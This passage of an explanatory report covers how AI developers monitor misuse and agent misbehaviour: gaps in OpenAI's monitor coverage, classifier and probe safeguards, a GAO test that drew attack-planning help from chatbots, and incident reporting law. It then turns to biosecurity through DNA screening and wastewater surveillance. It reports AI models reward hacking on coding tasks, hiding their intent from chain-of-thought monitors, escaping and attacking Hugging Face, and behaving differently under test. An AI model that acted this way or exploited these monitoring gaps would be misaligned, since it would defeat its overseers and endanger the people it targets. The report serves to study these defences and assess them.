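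They also estimated that only 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents using GPT-5.5 or a model at least as powerful was eligible for the monitor's review, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Suppose a monitor recognises 90% of the threats it reads, and threats are as common in unmonitored traffic as elsewhere. With 75% coverage it would catch about 68% of all threats, and with 94% coverage about 85%. It would catch a smaller share if agents behaved badly more often in unmonitored traffic.

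According to Diario TI, the monitor may also have failed to review about 10% of eligible Codex traffic between May and July. Testing a monitor on a set of transcripts doesn't reveal this kind of fault, because in such a test the monitor always receives the transcript.

The review covered the system as it stood on 21 July, before the expansion, so it does not assess the October version. In its first announcement, METR relayed OpenAI's assurance that OpenAI had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards. METR corrected this on 29 October because one repair was still under way. Neither organisation has checked the repairs.

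The public also knows only part of what the researchers found. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. A company has good reasons to keep its monitor's weak points secret, but this arrangement also lets it influence what others learn about its failures. METR and Redwood described the exercise as a pilot and expect later ones to be more open.

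### Classifiers that block an answer

OpenAI's internal monitors mostly review actions after they happen. To stop a customer from getting dangerous instructions, a company needs an inline monitor, which runs while the model writes its answer.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-studied example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules for which content to allow and which to block, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic then used language models to generate many harmless and harmful conversations based on the rules, and trained the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway, so users don't have to wait for a check on the finished answer.

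Anthropic tested the classifiers with 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get forbidden information. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, a reduction of about 95%. They also raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

People also spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version. None found a single method that worked on most of the forbidden questions and produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. But that version refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the strong result against human attackers came from a different version than the fairly low refusal rate.

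Anthropic published a successor that needs less computing power in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system, much like OpenAI's layers. A probe on the model's activations helps to screen every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that uses more computing power. That classifier reads the answer together with the conversation before it, because a passage that looks harmless alone may be dangerous as a reply to a particular question. The system uses one-fortieth of the computing power needed to run that classifier on every exchange. It refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000.

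Even if a service refused only 0.05% of requests, it would refuse 500,000 out of every billion, nearly all of them from harmless users. Those users only have to rephrase a question, but the company could not report every refused request to the police.

Google DeepMind has studied probes for detecting attempts to use its Gemini models for hacking. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels, Wang and colleagues found that existing probes, trained on short texts, became unreliable on long ones. This matters because hacking requests may include a lot of code. New designs handled long texts better, but the probes also needed varied training examples to cope with long conversations and deliberate attempts to mislead them. Using a language model to check only the cases where a probe's result was uncertain gave the best accuracy for the money. Google has since added probes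 of this kind to Gemini.

Governments have helped test safeguards too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint tests of its protections against biological misuse, but gives no detection rates. In a separate test of ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a web browser, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security flaws. Its specialists built an attack that bypassed several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. They initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, which shows how hard it can be to judge one safeguard without testing the whole product.

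These results are for known categories of harm. Recall may be much lower on unfamiliar requests, such as those from the toxin researchers described in Anthropic's September report.

### When a model's reasoning reveals less

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, has been one of the most useful kinds of evidence for monitors. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that planned to cheat on coding tasks and wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A second language model could read this and raise an alarm. Without the chain of thought, a person might have had to check thousands of lines of code to find the cheating.

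OpenAI tried penalising a model during training whenever a monitor found a bad intention in its reasoning. In most cases, the model kept misbehaving but stopped writing down what it intended. OpenAI therefore recommended that developers leave the reasoning alone during training, even though parts of it may then be unfit to show to users.

OpenAI applies the same principle in its October system. When a monitor flags a sample of training activity, the company does not change the model's reward or remove the sample from training. The monitor also runs separately from the training process so that its results don't shape the model. The drawback is that the model may continue to receive rewards for behaviour that OpenAI knows is bad. The company has to correct that behaviour in some other way, such as by changing the task that encouraged it.

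Reasoning can also become less informative without such penalties. OpenAI defines "monitorability" as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It reported that monitorability fell for GPT-6 Astra, and says that advanced models have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI warns that if monitorability falls similarly in later models, it would "soon have significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors".

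The decline weakens the layers that OpenAI's system relies on most, since both the reviewer and the investigating agent read the model's reasoning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans openly. If a later model did the same things without explaining them, the replay would be a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI would notice. A model with more control over its reasoning doesn't necessarily use it to hide anything, and OpenAI is studying whether it can reverse the decline.

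Probes and network records depend less on what a model writes. An agent that connects to a forbidden server leaves a trace in the network log whatever its reasoning contains, and a probe may pick up a pattern in the model's activations that never appears in the text. But a network log shows the connection only after the agent has made it, whereas readable reasoning can reveal a plan beforehand. A probe gives a score without an explanation, so somebody still has to find out what the model was doing.

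### Customers whose data the company doesn't keep

A version of OpenAI's system also monitors outside customers when they use tools with models that have reached the company's critical level for hacking. It can pause conversations and automatically alert business customers. Unlike the internal version, it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI staff. An alert is useless if the customer is the attacker, so the system must then rely on the pause.

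The external version covers only some of the ways customers' software can connect to the models. It is also bound by OpenAI's agreements not to keep certain customers' data. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want such agreements, because stored conversations can leak. But when the data isn't kept, the monitor may have little context for judging a request. It can block an answer that is dangerous by itself, but it can't combine evidence from several weeks if the earlier conversations no longer exist.

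A company could keep a short record of suspicion, such as a risk score for each account, and delete the conversations. This would preserve some of the evidence and protect privacy better than keeping the text, but an investigator who later received an alarm would have nothing to read and could not tell whether the user was a toxicology student or a poisoner.

### Threats that nobody has seen before

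Developers build monitors around known failures, but new models fail in ways developers haven't seen before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that could work on one problem for a long time. This persistence made the model useful, but also gave it more opportunities to do something its users didn't want. When employees began using it, it failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, and restored it in limited form only after writing new tests and adding a monitor that follows the whole course of a task.

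Better tests before release can reduce this problem, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI compared how models responded to warnings in tests and in real use. It found that models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but less useful for predicting how often a particular model would misbehave.

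Another approach is to look for signs that something has gone wrong without deciding in advance what it might be. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a reasoning model can study users' reactions to find misbehaviour that OpenAI's researchers didn't know about. If many users complain that an agent deleted their files, the complaints can expose the problem even if nobody wrote a check for it. This works for mistakes that annoy users, but not when the user wants the harmful result, because someone who has just received good instructions for an attack has no reason to complain.

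### An undercover test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers, and published the results on 18 November. Investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to plan an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and the other two to a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid.

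All four chatbots refused some requests, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to make plans that experts judged largely viable. However, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), some plans had inaccurate maps, and one proposed a date when the targeted event wasn't taking place.

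It is less clear whether any company noticed. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a technical error. IBTimes UK mentions no reaction from the fourth. At most three companies noticed something, and none stopped the investigators before they got what they wanted. A late suspension might still help against a real attacker, who would need time to buy materials and build a device, but only if the company also warned somebody who could intervene.

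One trial on each chatbot can't establish how often companies catch such users. If each company stopped half of them in time, there would still be a one in 16 chance that all four missed the investigators. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests were too few for statistical significance and could not show which chatbot was safest. Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured how much the chatbots added to an ordinary internet search. This is a fair criticism of any claim that AI made the attacks easier, but not of the finding that the conversations went on for hours without anyone stepping in.

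All four companies say their safeguards have improved since the spring. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) said the company uses monitoring, human review and enforcement against misuse, and that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses with GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. As with the Hugging Face replay, the company was testing itself on a case it already knew.

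SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, pointed out that GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States, which the company treats as less risky than free or foreign ones. That may be reasonable on average, since paying customers are easier to identify, but it also means the company watches a dangerous person less closely if they have such an account.

OpenAI reviewed the test and found that three responses fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). If those were the only ones among the 325, about 99% of the responses were acceptable by OpenAI's standards, yet the investigators still obtained usable information for an attack. A classifier that judged each answer separately could have worked as intended almost every time. To catch the investigators, OpenAI would have needed a monitor that read the whole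 series of requests, recognised the plan they formed, and alerted somebody within 12 hours.

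## Detecting a biological attack before and after release

Preparing a biological attack takes weeks or months, because the attacker must obtain materials, set up a laboratory and produce a pathogen. An alarm that comes several days late can therefore still be early enough to prevent a release. Even if the attacker uses an open-weight model, which chatbot classifiers and company records don't cover, the physical work can leave traces, such as an order for DNA or a contract with an outside laboratory.

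A biological attack may produce no noticeable signs for days or longer after release. People can pass on some infections before they feel ill, and the first patients may look like ordinary flu cases. But the harm happens over time, so even a late alarm can protect many people.

### Esvelt's plan

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) proposes defences against a biological attack both before and after release. Esvelt works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded two of the organisations building what he recommends.

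In 2022 he wrote that nobody had yet credibly identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. He estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates had the laboratory skills to exploit such a discovery. A single publication could therefore almost immediately give thousands of people the means to start a pandemic, leaving hardly any of what Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

Esvelt distinguishes attackers by what they want. States and extremists who want to coerce others have something to lose, so threats can partly deter them. "Zealots", who want mass death for its own sake, would hold back only if they believed an attack would fail. His main historical example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had a trained virologist running its biological weapons programme in the early 1990s.

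To delay such people, he would keep knowledge and materials from them. He proposes a treaty against experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic, modelled on the ban on nuclear tests. He would also make institutions liable if their research led to a catastrophe, for instance one with ten million deaths, and require them to insure against it, so that insurers would have to price the risk. Checks on DNA orders would limit access to materials. These measures are meant to give governments time to build an early-warning system and defences that prevent infection.

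The treaty would have a drawback, because scientists look for dangerous animal viruses partly to prevent natural pandemics. Esvelt replies that fewer than one in a hundred of these viruses causes a severe pandemic in a given century, so the ones scientists identify would probably never have reached people. He calculates that identifying them would kill a hundred people for each one it might save. This assumes that once a virus is known, there is a 1% chance each year that somebody deliberately releases it. He calls that figure conservative, but he bases it on only a few historical cases. If the true chance were one in 10,000 a year, the expected deaths would about equal the expected lives saved.

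### Checking orders for DNA

A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes this process from a supplier's point of view. The screening works like an inline monitor, but a person has time to do the checking because customers already have to wait for delivery and may hardly notice the delay.

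Screening has mostly been voluntary. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that members of an industry group that screens orders supplied about 80% of the world market. He presumed that other suppliers didn't screen because the software raised many false alarms, which they would have to pay experts to review. Gammack adds that a supplier that doesn't screen may win orders that a careful competitor delays or refuses.

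SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation that Esvelt helped to start, screens suppliers' orders automatically and for free. Suppliers encrypt each order before sending it, so the service can check it without learning the customer's trade secrets. The list of hazards stays on the central service, where its curators can update it immediately. They can also add a newly discovered hazard among many harmless decoys, so that anyone who reads the list can't tell which entry is real.

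*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the non-profit Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. DNA should remain cheap and easy to obtain for legitimate customers, and an attacker should find it hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

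A simple calculation shows why the last target matters. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, and each of them recognises 90% of dangerous ones. Screening would then stop 72% of attackers who chose a supplier at random. If attackers could try another supplier after each refusal, 63% would succeed within three attempts. If the first refusal led the police to the attacker, only 28% would succeed. But if attackers knew which suppliers didn't screen, screening might stop none of them.

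### The rules in 2026

The US government has changed its policy on nucleic acid screening several times. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, made screening a condition of federal funding through an executive order, and revoked that requirement in mid-2025. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a replacement, which takes full effect in October 2027.

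A new US policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen orders with software tested by NIST, the US standards agency. The screening services must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Direct reporting could prevent a failure to warn like the one before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

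The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. With a few exceptions for offline use, such a machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised. This matters because a laboratory with its own machine no longer needs to send every order to a supplier. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines.

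Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen, and most imaginable attackers would be among those customers. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that S. 3741 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. California is considering a similar state bill. Gammack supports a national law, partly because his company already pays for screening and some competitors don't.

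A US law can't control a foreign supplier that never sells to Americans. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies might adopt American standards to keep their access to the US market, and describes parallel initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

Better rules will not help much if the software fails to recognise dangerous orders. Most systems look for sequences that resemble known threats, but AI can help design sequences that look less like anything in nature. Monrad and colleagues say that many current methods may therefore need updating, and that they are supporting new ones. They also concede that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped, so they want to combine it with checks on outside laboratories and on sales of live pathogens. Investigators could then connect warning signs from several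 places.

### Finding an outbreak in sewage

If an attacker avoids all these checks and releases a pathogen, doctors may be slow to notice it. SecureBio, a US non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, is particularly concerned about "stealth" pathogens, which could spread very widely before they cause symptoms. HIV is the best-known natural example. SecureBio's researchers want to detect such a pathogen with metagenomic sequencing, which means reading all the genetic material in a sample without choosing in advance which organism to look for.

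Sewage contains material from everyone who uses the toilets connected to it. A laboratory filters a sample, extracts the DNA and RNA, and uses a machine to read around a billion short fragments. Software then looks for suspicious ones. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth biothreats* (Bradshaw, 2024) describes two main ways to do this.

Static detection flags a fragment based on its content, such as a resemblance to a known pathogen or signs of genetic engineering. One sample can be enough to raise an alarm, but the software relies on assumptions about what a threat looks like.

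Dynamic detection compares samples over time and looks for fragments that are new or becoming more common. Esvelt's plan relies on this method because every pandemic must grow exponentially at some stage, whatever causes it. The method needs a long series of samples, and it can flag something harmless that is spreading, such as a seasonal cold virus.

The number of fragments from a new virus depends on how many people have it. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, as SecureBio's detection project was then called, uses the term RA(1%) for the share of all fragments that come from a virus when 1% of people are infected. If a laboratory reads N fragments and a share p of people are infected, the expected number from the virus is

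fragments = N × RA(1%) × p / 0.01

Suppose RA(1%) is one in ten million for some new virus, and the laboratory reads a billion fragments a week. When one person in 10,000 is infected, it can expect to read one fragment of the virus, which nobody would notice if the virus was unknown. If infections double every three days, they increase about fivefold each week. The laboratory might count two fragments one week, ten the next and 50 the third. By then the growth would be fairly clear, and 0.5% of people would be infected.

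A virus that left a tenth as many fragments would reach the same count only when ten times as many people had it. With infections doubling every three days, this would take ten more days. The laboratory could avoid this delay by reading ten times as many fragments, but sequencing is the main cost in Esvelt's estimates. SecureBio (2025) did find that cold viruses were harder to detect in sewage than the virus that causes COVID-19, which was highly detectable.

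Someone also has to investigate an alarm, because even a correct detection may not mean an attack. SecureBio has software that starts from a suspicious fragment and reconstructs the genetic sequence around it. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes a case in which the team correctly detected a genetically engineered virus that turned out to be a harmless product of vaccine research nearby.

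Once investigators know a new pathogen's sequence, they can develop a test for that pathogen alone. Such tests are much more sensitive than sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, so other cities can use them to find out how far the pathogen has spread. *Testing wastewater for public health*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends a similar combination of untargeted sequencing for discovery and targeted sequencing for the most important known threats.

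### What a few days are worth

If infections double every T days, I₀ infections become I₀ × 2^(t/T) after t days. Waiting another d days gives I₀ × 2^((t+d)/T). Dividing the second number by the first shows that the delay multiplies infections by

2^(d/T)

If infections double every three days, a nine-day delay allows three doublings, so the response starts with eight times as many infections. The table gives the multiplier for other delays.

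| Doubling time | 4 days' delay | 7 days' delay | 14 days' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 days | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

This describes the early stage of an epidemic, before immunity or changes in behaviour slow it down, and gives only the number of infections when the response begins. An earlier alarm reduces the final toll by roughly the same factor as it reduces those infections if the response then stops the spread, but it saves nobody if the response has no effect.

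SecureBio and its partners achieved their fastest result so far on 16 March 2026, when they reported measles to a public-health partner seven days after the sample was collected. SecureBio believes it can reduce this to five days, and eventually to three with a large investment.

The time between samples adds to the delay. With weekly samples and a seven-day turnaround, the alarm comes an average of 10.5 days after a virus becomes detectable, because the next sample is 3.5 days away on average and the result takes another seven. With daily samples and a three-day turnaround, the average delay would be 3.5 days. If infections double every three days, raising the alarm seven days earlier would cut the number of infections by that point to a fifth.

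Detecting a slow pathogen a week earlier matters much less, as the bottom row of the table shows. Hospitals might take years to notice something like HIV, so almost any system that detected it would be a great improvement. Bradshaw therefore thinks detecting a stealth pathogen would bring major benefits even if one person in 100 had already caught it. Every day matters with a fast, severe disease, but doctors are also likely to notice it sooner, and sewage monitoring would then add only the days of warning before they did.

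### What the American network has found

SecureBio analyses sewage with university and other partners through a network called CASPER. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. The sites serve 13 million people, or about 4% of the US population. An outbreak that starts elsewhere would have to reach one of these areas before the network could find it.

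The network's measurements tracked the rise and fall of COVID-19, influenza A and RSV (another respiratory virus) in ordinary medical and sewage data, which is good evidence that the method reflects how common these infections are. All three are familiar, however, and a new virus could be much harder to detect.

By March 2026 the network had also detected measles 21 times. One detection came from a single case in an area with more than a million people, which is far more sensitive than the hypothetical calculation above suggests. But a few fragments are enough to identify measles because its sequence is known, whereas detecting an unknown virus would require a pattern over several weeks. SecureBio also says it doesn't know how often the network missed measles in the areas it monitors.

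Some results are very precise. Near an international airport, the network found mumps virus that matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, probably from a recently vaccinated traveller. A simpler test for mumps might have led to an unnecessary search for an outbreak.

The description of CASPER mentions two static methods, automatic alerts for known pathogens and a search for signs of genetic engineering. It doesn't mention routine alarms based on exponential growth, so the network's published detections don't yet show that the central part of Esvelt's proposal works in practice.

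As the amount of data grew, reviewers risked being overwhelmed by suspicious fragments. SecureBio now gives the fragments to leading AI models, along with a search tool and written criteria, and the models handle the clear cases. This has reduced the reviewers' work by about 80%. SecureBio gives no figure for how often the models dismiss a fragment that an expert would have kept.

### Where to take samples

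Sewage sampling covers many people at low cost, but a rare infection can be too diluted to detect in a large sample. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a new virus, and a static method can find it only if at least one in 1,000 contributors is infected. Sewage from a million people will almost never reach that threshold. A pool of nasal swabs from 100 people will usually include none from an infected person, but if it includes one, the share is one in 100 and the laboratory can find the virus. With 100 such pools, the chance that at least one includes a swab from an infected person is about 63%.

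SecureBio's swab programme in Boston had collected over 16,000 swabs by March 2026 and has recovered almost complete genomes of several cold viruses. In late 2025 it was collecting up to 800 swabs a week. At that rate, it would have a 55% chance of sampling at least one infected person in a week if one Bostonian in 1,000 had a given virus, but only an 8% chance if one in 10,000 did. Swabbing requires staff and willing volunteers, so costs rise quickly with the number of people swabbed.

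Sampling at a few airports can cover travellers from all over the world. Esvelt recommends daily sequencing of sewage from major air hubs and arriving flights. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) describes work with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the biotechnology company Ginkgo. The number of other microbes obscuring the viruses can affect detection more than whose sewage a laboratory collects. In an early comparison, human viruses made up a much larger share of the material in aircraft sewage than in city sewage.

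Air sampling may work where there are no sewers. Lungfish (2025), a monitoring programme linked to the same network, has collected viruses from the air in schools and airports, and detected COVID-19 and influenza A at a hospital in Zambia. SecureBio also contributed to a 2025 *Journal of Aerosol Science* study of indoor air sampling. Testing donated blood is another possibility, especially for an infection that doesn't affect the lungs or gut.

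In 2022, Esvelt, who wanted governments to build such a system, estimated that sequencing sewage at all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, or about $3 million per port. He estimated that a basic global system at major air hubs might cost only tens of millions. Both estimates cover detection but not the response.

Bradshaw suggests using the methods together. Cheap samples from large populations could provide the first hint, and swabs could then help find infected people. He thinks this might also make officials more willing to act, since identifiable patients are more persuasive than a rising line on a graph.

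### When the alarm comes too late for a vaccine

Early detection works best if a remedy already exists. In 2013, Israel's routine sewage monitoring found poliovirus in the town of Rahat. Health workers quickly gave out an oral vaccine, and the outbreak ended without paralysing any children.

There would be no vaccine ready for a new pathogen. Scientists can design one within a day of reading the pathogen's genetic sequence, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it take much longer. The American and G7 plans that Esvelt discusses aim to have a vaccine within 100 days. He points out that 100 days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of COVID-19, it had infected about a quarter of the US population and perhaps half of Europe's. An attacker who released a virus in several airports could make it spread even faster.

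If infections doubled every week, 1,000 infections would grow to about 20 million in the 100 days before the first vaccine was ready, unless something else slowed the spread. An alarm a week earlier would halve that number, which is worthwhile but far from enough. Esvelt still supports faster vaccine production and wants trials to begin during an outbreak. He objects only to relying on vaccines as the main defence, since scientists have tried for decades to make vaccines for some viruses, including HIV, without success.

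Rapid tests could arrive sooner. If everyone tested daily and stayed home when infected, many epidemics would stop. But the test must detect the infection before a person becomes very contagious, and people have to cooperate. Tracing contacts by hand would probably be too slow for influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after catching it. Esvelt also suggests a phone app that warns users when the infection reaches a friend of a friend of a friend, so they can take precautions before it reaches them.

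### Protective equipment and clean air

Esvelt wants to give essential workers equipment that prevents infection altogether, so they can keep supplying food, water, power, policing and medical care. He has in mind an improved powered respirator, in which a battery-driven fan pushes filtered air into a mask. It would have to be comfortable, leave most of the face visible and protect untrained users. Such equipment did not exist at an affordable price in 2022, though he thought developing it required no scientific breakthrough.

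A respirator has to be extremely effective for people to trust it during a deadly epidemic. Esvelt estimates that someone in a small room with a measles patient might encounter as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus. A correctly worn respirator with the best filters would reduce this to between one and six, which might still be too many without another way to kill the virus.

He estimates that about 10% of the US population are workers who would need this equipment, half of them in healthcare. Providing for one person in seven, to be safe, should cost less than $300 per person. If that means $300 per worker, the US total would be about $14 billion.

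Respirators work even if nobody has identified the pathogen, so governments can stockpile them in advance. But people won't wear them at work every day without a reason, so someone still has to notice the outbreak, and the respirators have to reach workers within days. They would be of little use against a stealth pathogen that nobody had detected.

Cleaner indoor air reduces transmission even before anyone detects an outbreak. Ventilation removes some of the virus that people breathe out, and ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling can kill more of it. The effect of even a partial reduction compounds over time. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and infections double every three days. After 30 days, one infection has become about 1,000. If cleaner air prevented a third of transmissions, each person would infect two others, and one infection would become only about 80 in the same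 time. Reaching 1,000 would take about 48 days instead of 30, giving an early-warning system 18 more days to detect the outbreak before it reached that size.

Cleaner air would stop the epidemic only if it prevented two thirds of transmissions, so that each person infected only one other. For a disease as contagious as measles, it would have to prevent well over 90%. Many infections happen at home or in close conversation, where equipment in offices and schools has little effect.

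Esvelt's most ambitious proposal is far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills viruses and bacteria but doesn't appear to penetrate the outer layer of the skin or eyes. A dose of 1–2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90% of airborne pathogens. An American professional body limits skin exposure to 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day. Spread evenly over eight hours, that dose is enough to reduce airborne pathogens by 90% every one to two minutes.

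This would clear the air in a room quite quickly, but two people talking breathe each other's air within seconds. Esvelt suggested lamps about 60 times as bright that switch on only when someone speaks, coughs or sneezes. Such lamps would require more efficient light sources and proof that the higher doses are safe. He acknowledged that there were few safety studies and that nobody had tested how much the light reduces infections in human populations.

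In 2022, far-UVC lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres. Esvelt hopes employers will eventually pay for cheaper ones to reduce sick leave, since common infections cost the US economy about $300 billion a year. If they do, buildings could become safer even if nobody believes an attack is likely. However, SecureBio says it is no longer actively working on respirators or far-UVC.

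## What must happen after an alarm

Health officials who learn of an outbreak can test people, trace their contacts and order quarantines. An AI company whose monitor detects an attack on somebody else's computers can act only within its own service. It can stop its model, but the target has to remove the intruder from its network, and other AI companies have to act if the attacker switches to their models.

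### From the monitor to the people at risk

Somebody at the company first has to confirm the alarm. Missing context often delays this, as do false alarms and working hours. For example, a record may show that an agent copied a database but not whether it had permission, and the person who knows may be a customer asleep in another time zone.

Somebody then has to stop the system, and needs the authority to do so. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test run behind the alarm didn't have to stop. An engineer who stops a large run by mistake wastes expensive computing and may have to explain the decision to senior managers. A company can make it easier to stop a run by deciding in advance that any responder may do so, and that it won't blame anyone for a reasonable mistake.

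If the attacker runs an open-weight model on rented computers, the hosting company can stop it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that such companies can suspend access to the hardware that a runaway AI system needs to spread. But someone has to tell them which machines to look at. If the attacker owns the computers, the target may only be able to cut the connection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists "interruptibility" among ten principles for managing AI agents. It notes that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, the businesses that use them, cloud companies and open-source projects, and that none of them can make agents safe alone.

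Warning the target can take longer than stopping the model. The AI company may know only a server's address, so it has to find out who owns it and reach someone who can act, even at night or on a weekend. An unexpected message telling staff to reset their passwords also looks a lot like a phishing attempt. A useful warning therefore goes to a contact the target has published in advance and lists the accounts, addresses and times involved.

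Company lawyers may want to review the evidence before anyone outside the company sees it. Suppose the review takes a day and reaching the target's security staff takes two hours. If the company waits for the review before calling, it warns the target about 26 hours after the alarm instead of two.

The company's managers also decide whether to notify the government. They may hesitate because they are unsure the event is serious enough to report, as OpenAI was before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A government can warn other likely targets and bring in agencies with their own powers, but only if the report reaches an official who understands it.

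Warnings to other AI companies matter because attackers switch models. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to share information about risks and safety as members of an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. CyberCartel, the group that attacked Latin American financial companies, also used models from xAI and Moonshot, which aren't on that list. Competitors may be reluctant to admit that someone misused their model, and privacy rules can prevent them from sharing conversations. They could still share technical details such as the addresses of the attacker's servers.

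### What the reporting laws require

The European Union, California and New York have set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents. The EU's deadlines are in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers of models with "systemic risk" can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that don't sign have to show this another way.

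The table gives the main deadlines that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
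| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU code also has deadlines for other kinds of harm. To encourage prompt reports, it says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The American laws rely partly on fines of up to $1 million in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York, which the largest developers could easily afford.

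Zhang and colleagues compare the lengths of the deadlines but don't say when each one starts, which can matter more. The next table applies three possible starting points to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Clock starts | 24-hour deadline | 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet, 00:06 on 8 July | 00:06 on 9 July | 00:06 on 11 July |
| OpenAI's security tool raises an alarm, 12:03 on 19 July | 12:03 on 20 July | 12:03 on 22 July |
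| OpenAI recognises its role, 20 July | 21 July | 23 July |

Hugging Face's settings first leaked at 04:38 on 11 July, and the company cut off the agents on 13 July. Only the deadlines in the first row fall before the leak, and OpenAI could not have met them because it didn't yet know about the escape. A deadline that runs from discovery, even a one-hour deadline, does not speed up discovery. It may even discourage companies from monitoring, because a company without monitors rarely discovers anything it has to report.

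A deadline can still shorten the delay after discovery. Under a 72-hour limit, the developer in the Medicare case would have reported to the government one to five weeks earlier. To shorten the delay before discovery, a law would have to require monitoring or make companies liable for harm that a reasonable monitor would have caught.

Even a prompt report doesn't stop an attack, because the office that receives it can't switch off the developer's model or remove an intruder from a hospital's network. If data theft begins within four minutes, a report 24 hours later mainly helps investigators and protects others.

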